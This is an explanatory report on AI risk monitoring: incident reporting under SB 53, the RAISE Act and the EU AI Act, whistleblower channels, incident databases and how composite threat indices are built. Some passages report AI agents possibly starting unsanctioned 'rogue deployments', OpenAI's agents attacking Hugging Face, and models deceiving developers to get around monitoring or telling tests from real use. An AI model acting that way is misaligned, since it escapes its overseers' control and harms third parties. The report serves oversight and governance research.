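# Institutions for monitoring AI risks: threat indices, source attribution and audits of development decisions

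## What monitoring bodies are meant to do

A monitoring body for AI is a public or private organization that collects evidence about the risks of AI systems and reports it to people outside the companies that build them. Some existing bodies keep public databases of accidents, others test models or grade the companies that make them, and one, the European Union's AI Office, enforces a law. Their hardest cases come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Researchers have also proposed institutions that would do much more than the present ones, with tasks ranging from gathering accident reports to checking whether a company had good grounds for releasing a model.

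### Who holds the evidence and who bears the harm

The basic argument for monitoring is that developers know things about their models that governments, customers and the public mostly do not, such as what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI risk with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, describes this imbalance. Outside scientists cannot get the same information by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public.

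Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the companies that develop it. If someone uses a model to make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and none of it appears in the developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure. A company has still less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, even when it acts in good faith, and it may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing.

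Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's properties and risks at release, and some also publish risk reports, which give the developer's own judgement of its models' dangers and the reasons for it. But readers cannot check these documents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, show whether its result applies in other settings, or reveal whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

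### Why publishing more does not settle it

One remedy is for companies to publish more, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but some secrets are legitimate. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help that person, so developers already withhold such details. They also have trade secrets and model security to protect. Bengio and colleagues add that withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons a company has for withholding information.

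Even with complete publication, most readers would need an expert to interpret what was published. Many benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. A legislator who reads that a model scored 40 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge learns very little unless a specialist can say whether the test measured what its name suggests.

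When developers let outsiders see non-public material, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems in house. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often comes before any public release. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, examined internal deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small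 "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. Published documents alone would probably not have been enough to reach that judgement.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that the field lacks concepts more than it lacks access. He says "AI safety" means at least four different things to different communities, so laws and summits address different problems under the same name. He proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year, modelled on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear deterrence. The institute would study actors and incentives, so it would need no access to proprietary models. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, but while such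 an institute could explain why a company might hide a bad test result, it could not find out whether one had. Its planned post-incident analyses, which are meant to establish shared facts, would still depend on someone getting those facts from the company.

There is some direct evidence that outside access helps uncover safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States found such problems in unreleased models, and that the developers then fixed them. The companies had agreed to these tests, so the results show little about what an inspector would find at an unwilling company.

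### The five functions

The work of a full monitoring institution divides into five functions, and each relies on the ones before it.

The institution first has to collect signals (reports, test results and warnings) before anyone knows which of them matter. Aviation does this through mandatory incident reporting. For AI, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted without authorization, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses deserve as much attention as accidents. Brundage and colleagues note, as a lesson from aviation and other safety-critical industries, that near misses often give early warning of an eventual failure.

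The next function is to condense the evidence into a threat index, because many separate reports are difficult to compare with last year's. A threat index is a score, grade or level that summarizes many pieces of evidence about a danger, or about how well someone manages it. For example, many cities publish an air quality index that summarizes the levels of several pollutants.

Source attribution means establishing where a threat comes from, either by dividing a total risk among its sources or by tracing one incident to a system, an operator and a cause. The London physician John Snow did the latter in 1854, when he traced a cholera outbreak in Soho to a water pump in Broad Street.

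Most AI threats stem from a development decision, which is a developer's choice to train, scale up, use internally, release, restrict or pause a model. In an audit of such a decision, people outside the company use non-public evidence to check the developer's claims and conduct against stated criteria. Accountants similarly inspect a listed company's books, which shareholders never see, and then publish an opinion on its accounts.

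Finally, the institution has to report to someone who can act, such as a regulator, a company's board or an insurer. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988, supplies scientific assessments to the governments that make climate policy.

### Audits and evaluations, danger and conduct

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between audits and evaluations, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An evaluation measures or characterizes the properties of a model, system or organization. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in their sense, does both, against relevant standards and with deep access to non-public information.

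An outsider with access to a model can measure how well it finds flaws in software. But the outsider needs documents and interviews to learn whether the company tested the same version it later released, whether its own policy called for extra safeguards at that score, and who overruled whom when staff disagreed. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organization by one component examined in isolation. METR's work reflects this difference in access, since its *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without company involvement, but lists all three of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as partnerships.

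Most outside work on AI is still evaluation. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. But they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

Indices need a similar separation, between how companies behave and how dangerous their models are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on how they govern themselves. In 2025, according to Wallsten, the best overall grade among seven leading companies was a C+, and none scored above a D for its planning on existential safety. An index of danger would instead estimate how much harm the models could do. A company may earn a better grade by improving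 its policies in the same year that it releases a model far more useful to criminals. A small firm with a weak model and no policies would get a bad grade while endangering hardly anyone.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the price of insurance might come close to an index of danger. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so premiums could turn scattered opinions about AI risk into a figure that changes with the evidence. But premiums also reflect a company's precautions, so they wouldn't measure the hazard alone. Insurers would also need verified information from audits to set sensible premiums.

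### Earlier proposals

Two proposals did much to define what such an institution might do. Incident databases at the time recorded tangible harms from deployed AI systems but not near misses, vulnerabilities or anticipated risks, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report these themselves. Details of training runs, including upcoming ones, would go only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that shared such information themselves.

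These categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability, so it is unclear whether competitors should see it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give examples rather than a rule. They also set demanding conditions for the government body that receives the information. It would need strong information security, technical competence, legal authority and independence. The scheme still relies on developers' own accounts, which auditors would need to check.

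*The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes a broader institution modeled on the IPCC. The observatory would run a standardized global database of incidents and a registry of the most consequential AI systems, chosen by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and the stakes. It would also bring together knowledge about AI's effects on areas such as work, education, media and health care, and publish an annual report with scenarios for technologies likely to arrive within two or three years. Governments, scientific bodies and universities would be members and would nominate the contributors. The observatory would provide facts and analysis and leave prescriptions to governments, which Mulgan and colleagues consider essential to its legitimacy.

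The comparison with climate science has an important limit, because the IPCC assesses research that is largely open to any scientist, whereas a single company holds much of the evidence about a frontier model. Mulgan and colleagues seem aware of this, since they add a channel for whistleblowers and complain that much about AI is opaque, "often deliberately". Yet auditing companies is not among their observatory's four tasks. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do this under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts, and that unsupervised private auditors might merely tick boxes.

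### The bodies that exist

Parts of these proposals now exist in separate organizations. The *International AI Safety Report* resembles the observatory's annual report and likewise makes no policy recommendations. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* describes a database of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers, along with a catalogue that classifies incidents. In late 2026 the main bodies are these:

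| Body | Who runs it | Functions | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit funded by donations | Collecting (model tests), attribution, auditing (reviews of risk reports), reporting | No |
| AVERI | Research institute | Auditing (proposes methods and standards) | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Collecting (tests before release), reporting | No, developers take part voluntarily |
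| EU AI Office | European Commission | Collecting, checking compliance | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Collecting | No |
| OECD incident monitor | OECD, an intergovernmental organization | Collecting | No |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | MIT FutureTech, with the University of Queensland | Collecting and classifying, reviewing how organizations respond | No |
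| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Index of company conduct | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with staff from the UK institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute | Reporting to governments | No |

Many monitoring bodies collect information about AI risks, but far fewer attribute incidents to their sources. The clearest example of attribution is METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

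Several of the nine bodies are also linked by people or funding, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected bodies would be. Sean McGregor directs the organization behind the AI Incident Database, co-founded AVERI and advises the MIT initiative. Bengio chairs the international report and co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing*. The UK institute helps fund METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

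A monitoring body without legal power depends on the consent of the companies it monitors. METR allowed each company in its 2026 risk assessment to withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers of the published report cannot tell whether any others began and withdrew.

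## How incidents and warning signs reach a monitoring body

A monitoring body can learn about an AI incident from a developer legally required to report it, someone involved who reports it voluntarily and in confidence, an employee who bypasses the company, or an outsider who notices it. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents came to light because the victim, Hugging Face, detected an intrusion into its data processing systems and announced it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the announcement.

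### Compulsory reports in the United States

The first American law to compel such reports was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to any company that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

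- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

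A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

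The report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask follow-up questions.

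The office and the Attorney General may pass these reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot get them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators may receive versions with trade secrets blacked out. From 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated information.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, even when no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

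The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's reporting rules, including the four kinds of critical safety incident and the short form. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The main difference, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, is that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The New York deadline also runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often.

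The New York office will be somewhat better placed to ask questions. Each large developer must name three contacts and make its point of contact responsible for receiving inquiries. The act does not explicitly require the company to answer them, and it sets no deadline. But the office can make rules, and the act mentions that these could cover information after a critical safety incident.

### Compulsory reports in the European Union

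The EU has two separate incident-reporting requirements. One, *Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring and policing. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

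Article 73 requires more of the company after the report than either American law does. The provider must investigate, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also tell them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Without this rule, a company that fixed a fault in good faith could destroy the evidence of it in the process.

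However, the duty applies to few systems so far. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, the general start date that the amended EU AI Act keeps in *Article 113*. But the amendment postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these rules will apply from December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

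The other duty requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this category. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the act.

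Reports under the Code contain far more than the American ones. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The company updates this report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed.

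Through the AI Office, the Commission has also been able to request information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Orrick reports that recent amendments clarify the AI Office's powers to inspect remotely and on site.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
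| SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | No express power |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Developer must name a contact for inquiries; office may add duties by rule |
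| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in force, but high-risk rules postponed) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Provider must cooperate |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, under a binding duty) | Serious incident with a general-purpose model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | AI Office can request information and model access |

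### Why compulsory reports go missing

The Hugging Face attack shows how a reporting law can miss an important event. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now calls its narrow scope a mistake. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth requires none of these, although *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) omits it when describing the reporting threshold. But the fourth category concerns models that deceive their own developer, rather than break-ins at another company's servers.

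The Code of Practice has a category that fits much better, serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. A company must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Because the five days start only then, a company that monitors its agents badly can find out late and still meet the deadline.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarizes the resulting recommendations of 18 November, which include wider incident reporting but still need legislation.

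Even with a lower threshold, the developer would still decide whether an event qualifies before any official hears of it, and unclear definitions make it easier to decide that it doesn't. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, finds in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives providers some leeway. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 to clear up some of this vagueness, but the draft states that it does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

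Reports also need an authority to receive them. The trade outlet Forkast reported that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 EU countries had fully designated the authorities meant to oversee the act.

These rules do little to collect near misses. Under the Code, companies include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, and a near miss can oblige a company to update its risk report to the AI Office. A near miss alone does not trigger an incident report. The American category of deceptive models comes closest to covering near misses, since it can apply when nobody has been harmed.

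### Confidential voluntary reports

Aviation has had a channel for such events since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

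The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead, through the FAA-funded Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant files a report that describes the event and gives a name and telephone number. Experienced aviation staff read it for NASA and can call the reporter if something is unclear. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. After any follow-up questions, they return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and remove details from the account that could identify the people involved. Reports selected for full analysis then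 go into a public database without names.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years, and if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence. The pilot can prove the report was filed in time with the dated slip from NASA.

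The system has received more than two million reports and produced many warnings about confusing charts, procedures and equipment. Its effect on the accident rate is hard to establish. American flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, better crew training and instruments that warn pilots when the ground is close, and there is no similar country to compare against that made these improvements without a reporting system.

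Nobody can use the reports to calculate error rates either, because filing is voluntary. The waiver gives the strongest reason to file to people who suspect that a controller has already noticed their mistake. A rise in reports about a runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous, or that talk among the pilots who use it has led more of them to file.

None of the four AI rules creates a receiver like NASA. A monitoring body without enforcement powers could take on the role, but removing names would protect people less than it does in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation, so a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any crew. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual failure in a large training run might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even with names removed. The body might have to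 keep the accounts secret and publish only general lessons.

An AI engineer would also gain less than a pilot from the kind of immunity the FAA offers. A regulator can suspend a pilot's licence, while engineers mostly have to fear their employer. So a confidential reporting channel for AI staff would need to protect them from dismissal more than from fines.

### Do penalties drive reports away?

The usual argument for immunity is that people who expect punishment keep quiet. Denmark provided unusually direct evidence when it changed its law in 2001 to let aviation staff report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in its first year. Incidents can't have become more than sixty times as common in that time, so many earlier ones must have gone unreported.

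That comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from ending penalties, because the reform also kept reports out of the press and gave staff a new reporting system, promoted by a campaign. A rise in reports also doesn't mean that accidents fell. Still, the jump is so large that it would be hard to explain if fear of legal or public consequences had played no part.

Critics reply that protection can shelter misconduct, as it has in aviation. The FAA let airlines avoid penalties if they disclosed their own violations and stopped committing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It then flew those planes on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them. An FAA supervisor nevertheless accepted the disclosure. The case became public after two FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress,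 and Southwest later agreed to pay a $7.5 million penalty.

The two cases are compatible because the Danish controllers were individuals reporting mistakes, while Southwest was a company that continued the violation after reporting it. The official who should have checked was too close to the airline. Immunity seems justified for prompt reports of honest errors. It should end when the conduct is deliberate or continues, and somebody other than the official who granted it needs to check for this.

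A law can also encourage reporting by forgiving an incident but severely punishing its concealment. SB 53 offers no leniency for reporting, and its penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the penalty begins to apply. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act. A company with a borderline incident may therefore decide not to report it, although the secrecy of the reports does reduce the harm that reporting could do to the company.

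### Insiders who speak up

Employees can report what a company has decided not to disclose, such as ignored warnings and unfavourable test results that outsiders cannot see. They can also report a danger before it causes an incident.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

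Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update an employee who reports a concern on the investigation every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director is not shared with that person.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act's other duties are legally binding, so a company that ignores them breaks California law and whistleblower protections apply. An employee who learns of an unreported critical safety incident can therefore report the company's failure to disclose it, which makes whistleblowing a check on mandatory incident reporting.

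The special protection does not cover many potential witnesses. An engineer who runs training jobs may see a model escape its restrictions but lack this protection because another team is responsible for safety risks. California's general whistleblower law still lets that engineer report a violation of the act, but it may not cover reports of a dangerous event that breaks no rule. The special protection also does not cover reports to journalists or private monitoring bodies, so an employee who takes evidence to a nonprofit such as METR cannot rely on it.

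Some insiders go public anyway. According to CalMatters, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues soon agreed with him. A warning like this gets attention and may lead officials to ask questions. But it contains little that an investigator can check, unlike a test log or an email in which someone overrules a safety team. People who have that kind of evidence risk more by disclosing it, because it can identify them and disclosure may breach their duty of confidentiality.

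The Attorney General can read employees' reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. The public cannot get the reports through records requests. From 2027, the Attorney General will send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated information.

### Detection from outside and the public databases

Victims, customers, security researchers and journalists can detect an incident without the developer's help, but only if it has visible effects outside the company's own systems. They usually know what the harm was but not which model caused it or what instructions it had. The Code of Practice requires developers to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents that outsiders have found, and to tell third parties about any direct reporting channels.

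The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit links to published reports of alleged harms, or near harms, involving AI, and anyone can submit one. Editors check whether each report meets their definition of an incident and group reports of the same event under one incident. Researchers then add labels from several classification schemes, such as the kind of harm and the technology involved. These schemes do not cover all entries equally.

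The OECD's monitor automatically searches a large stream of news articles for events involving AI, groups articles about the same event, and sorts the events by industry, type of harm and severity. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly have occurred. It finds many more events than volunteers could, but it can also misclassify an opinion piece as an incident or count one event as two. The European Commission says it wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework wherever possible, which would make official reports and news-based entries easier to compare.

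The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than looking for new ones. It uses a language model to classify each incident by cause and area of risk, and to score how severe the harm was. The model uses only the articles about each incident, so if a journalist doesn't know how many people lost money in a fraud, the score won't reflect the size of the loss.

All three therefore depend heavily on the press. Journalists write more about famous companies, children, celebrities and things that have not happened before. They are likely to report on a chatbot that insults a customer, while an automated system that wrongly turns down thousands of benefit claims may go unnoticed for years. The databases record few incidents from places with few reporters. As a kind of event becomes common, newspapers may stop covering it, and its count falls although the harm continues.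 Counts rose when ChatGPT made AI a popular subject and more journalists began looking for such stories. A rising total in these databases is therefore weak evidence that AI is doing more harm.

### Estimating what the databases miss

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unrecorded. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists use the same method with overlapping lists of patients.

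Suppose database A holds 120 incidents, database B holds 90, and 30 appear in both. A has found 30 of B's 90 incidents, or one third. If B's entries are a fair sample of all incidents, then A has found about one third of all incidents too. Since A holds 120, the total should be about 360:

120 × 90 / 30 = 360

Together the databases hold 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents, so the other 180, half the estimated total, are in neither. Chance alone makes that total uncertain. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 354, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 270 to 440.

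The larger problem is the assumption that being in A makes an incident no more likely to be in B. Two databases that read the same newspapers violate it. Imagine that there are really 540 incidents, of which 60 received wide press coverage and 480 received very little:

| Press coverage | All incidents | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Very little | 480 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
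| Total | 540 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

Within each row, the databases find incidents independently. A finds two thirds of the 60 well-covered incidents and B finds half, so they share one third, which is 20. The same calculation gives 10 shared incidents in the other row. The totals match the first example, so the formula again gives 360, but the true number is 540. Two thirds of the incidents are therefore missing from both databases, rather than the half that the formula implies. The well-covered incidents inflate the overlap, which makes both databases look more complete than they are.

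Incidents that never reach the press make this worse. If another 1,000 happened inside companies and no journalist heard of them, neither database could include them, and the estimate would still be 360. At best, the method estimates the number of incidents that could have been in the news.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if A reads only English newspapers and B mostly French ones, because they will share few incidents. It also happens if they describe the same incident so differently that nobody recognizes the match. The method fails with the MIT tracker, which takes its entries from the AI Incident Database and so overlaps with it by design.

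A list compiled independently of news coverage, such as the reports that developers must send to California, would be a much better second sample. Outsiders won't be able to use these reports, because the state will publish only anonymized totals and the comparison requires data on individual incidents. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services could make the comparison and publish only the result.

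## How a composite index is built and tested

A threat index built from many separate measurements is a composite index. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals with indices that rank countries, but the same steps apply to a threat index that grades AI companies. The builder defines what the index measures, chooses indicators, puts them on one scale, weights them, combines them, and tests how far the result depends on these choices. Every step involves judgement, so two competent builders with the same evidence can produce different rankings.

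### Definition and indicators

The OECD advises builders to decide what is worth measuring before they look at which data exist. That decision includes whether the indicators should measure effort or results. Some innovation indices, for example, add research spending to the number of new products. If the aim is to measure how well a country innovates, only the products belong in the index. An index of AI safety could count a company's safety researchers or measure how often its model helps with dangerous requests. A company that hired many researchers but ignored their advice would still score well on the first measure.

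Often the right data are unavailable, so the builder has to use a proxy. For example, a published security policy might stand in for the actual protection of model weights, which outsiders can't inspect.

Missing data cause more trouble. Some values are missing by chance, but others are missing because of what they would show. High earners, for instance, are less likely to state their income in a survey, and a company that tested its model badly has a reason to skip questions about testing. No statistical test reveals when this is happening. The index builder can fill the gap with the industry average, but then the company gains by staying silent. Counting the gap as zero instead gives a bad score to a careful company that doesn't answer surveys.

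### Putting indicators on one scale

Indicators come in different units, such as days, percentages and yes-or-no answers, so the builder has to convert them before adding them up. A common method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the company's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the group. The company with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. If a high value is bad, the builder subtracts the result from 1.

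Suppose three companies let outsiders test a model for 0, 10 and 40 days before release. Under min-max scaling, the company with 10 days scores 10/40, or 0.25. If a fourth company then joins the index with 100 days of testing, the 10-day company's score falls to 0.10, although its own testing period has not changed. The OECD warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores in this way. An index that tracks progress over several years therefore needs fixed end points, or grades with written standards.

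### Weighting and combining

The builder next decides how much weight to give each indicator. The OECD describes several statistical and survey methods for this, but concludes that "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever method the builder uses. Most indices weight every indicator equally, which is also a judgement and can have unintended effects. If two indicators measure almost the same thing, that thing counts twice. If the builder gives equal weight to groups of indicators, an indicator in a small group counts for more than one in a large group.

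The usual way to combine scores is the arithmetic mean, and the main alternative is the geometric mean. For n scores with equal weights, the formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

With unequal weights that add up to 1, the arithmetic version becomes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The geometric version raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

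The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A is excellent in one domain and poor in another, while company B is mediocre in both:

| Company | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The arithmetic mean puts A first, because A's strength in domain 1 makes up for its weakness in domain 2, while the geometric mean puts B first. The OECD gives a more extreme example. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.14.

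The two rules also create different incentives. If A gains half a point in either domain, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.25. Its geometric mean rises by about 0.45 if the gain is in its weak domain, but only about 0.12 if it is in its strong one. A company that wants a better geometric score therefore has more reason to improve its weaker domain.

The arithmetic mean suits domains that can substitute for each other, such as two teams that look for the same flaws. But many AI safeguards can't substitute for each other. A company might have poor security but excellent filters against misuse. A thief who copied the model's weights could run the model without the filters, so they would provide very little protection despite their high score.

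The geometric mean is better for dangers of this kind, but it still allows some compensation. If A raised its score in its weak domain to 1.5, its geometric mean would be 2.45 and it would overtake B. Where failure in one domain can defeat all the others, the index should use the lowest score or require a minimum score in every domain for a good grade. Using the lowest score, however, makes the whole result depend on one measurement, which may be wrong.

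Another option the OECD describes is to compare companies in pairs. For each pair, the builder adds up the weights of the indicators on which each company beats the other. The builder then looks for the overall ranking that agrees best with these comparisons. A huge lead on one indicator counts no more than a narrow one, so the size of a lead can't make up for several failures on other indicators. But this method discards information about how large the differences are.

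The scaling and averaging methods have to be compatible. Min-max scaling gives the worst company on each indicator a 0, and a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0. A builder who wants to use both has to change the scale first so that the lowest score is above 0.

### Testing the choices

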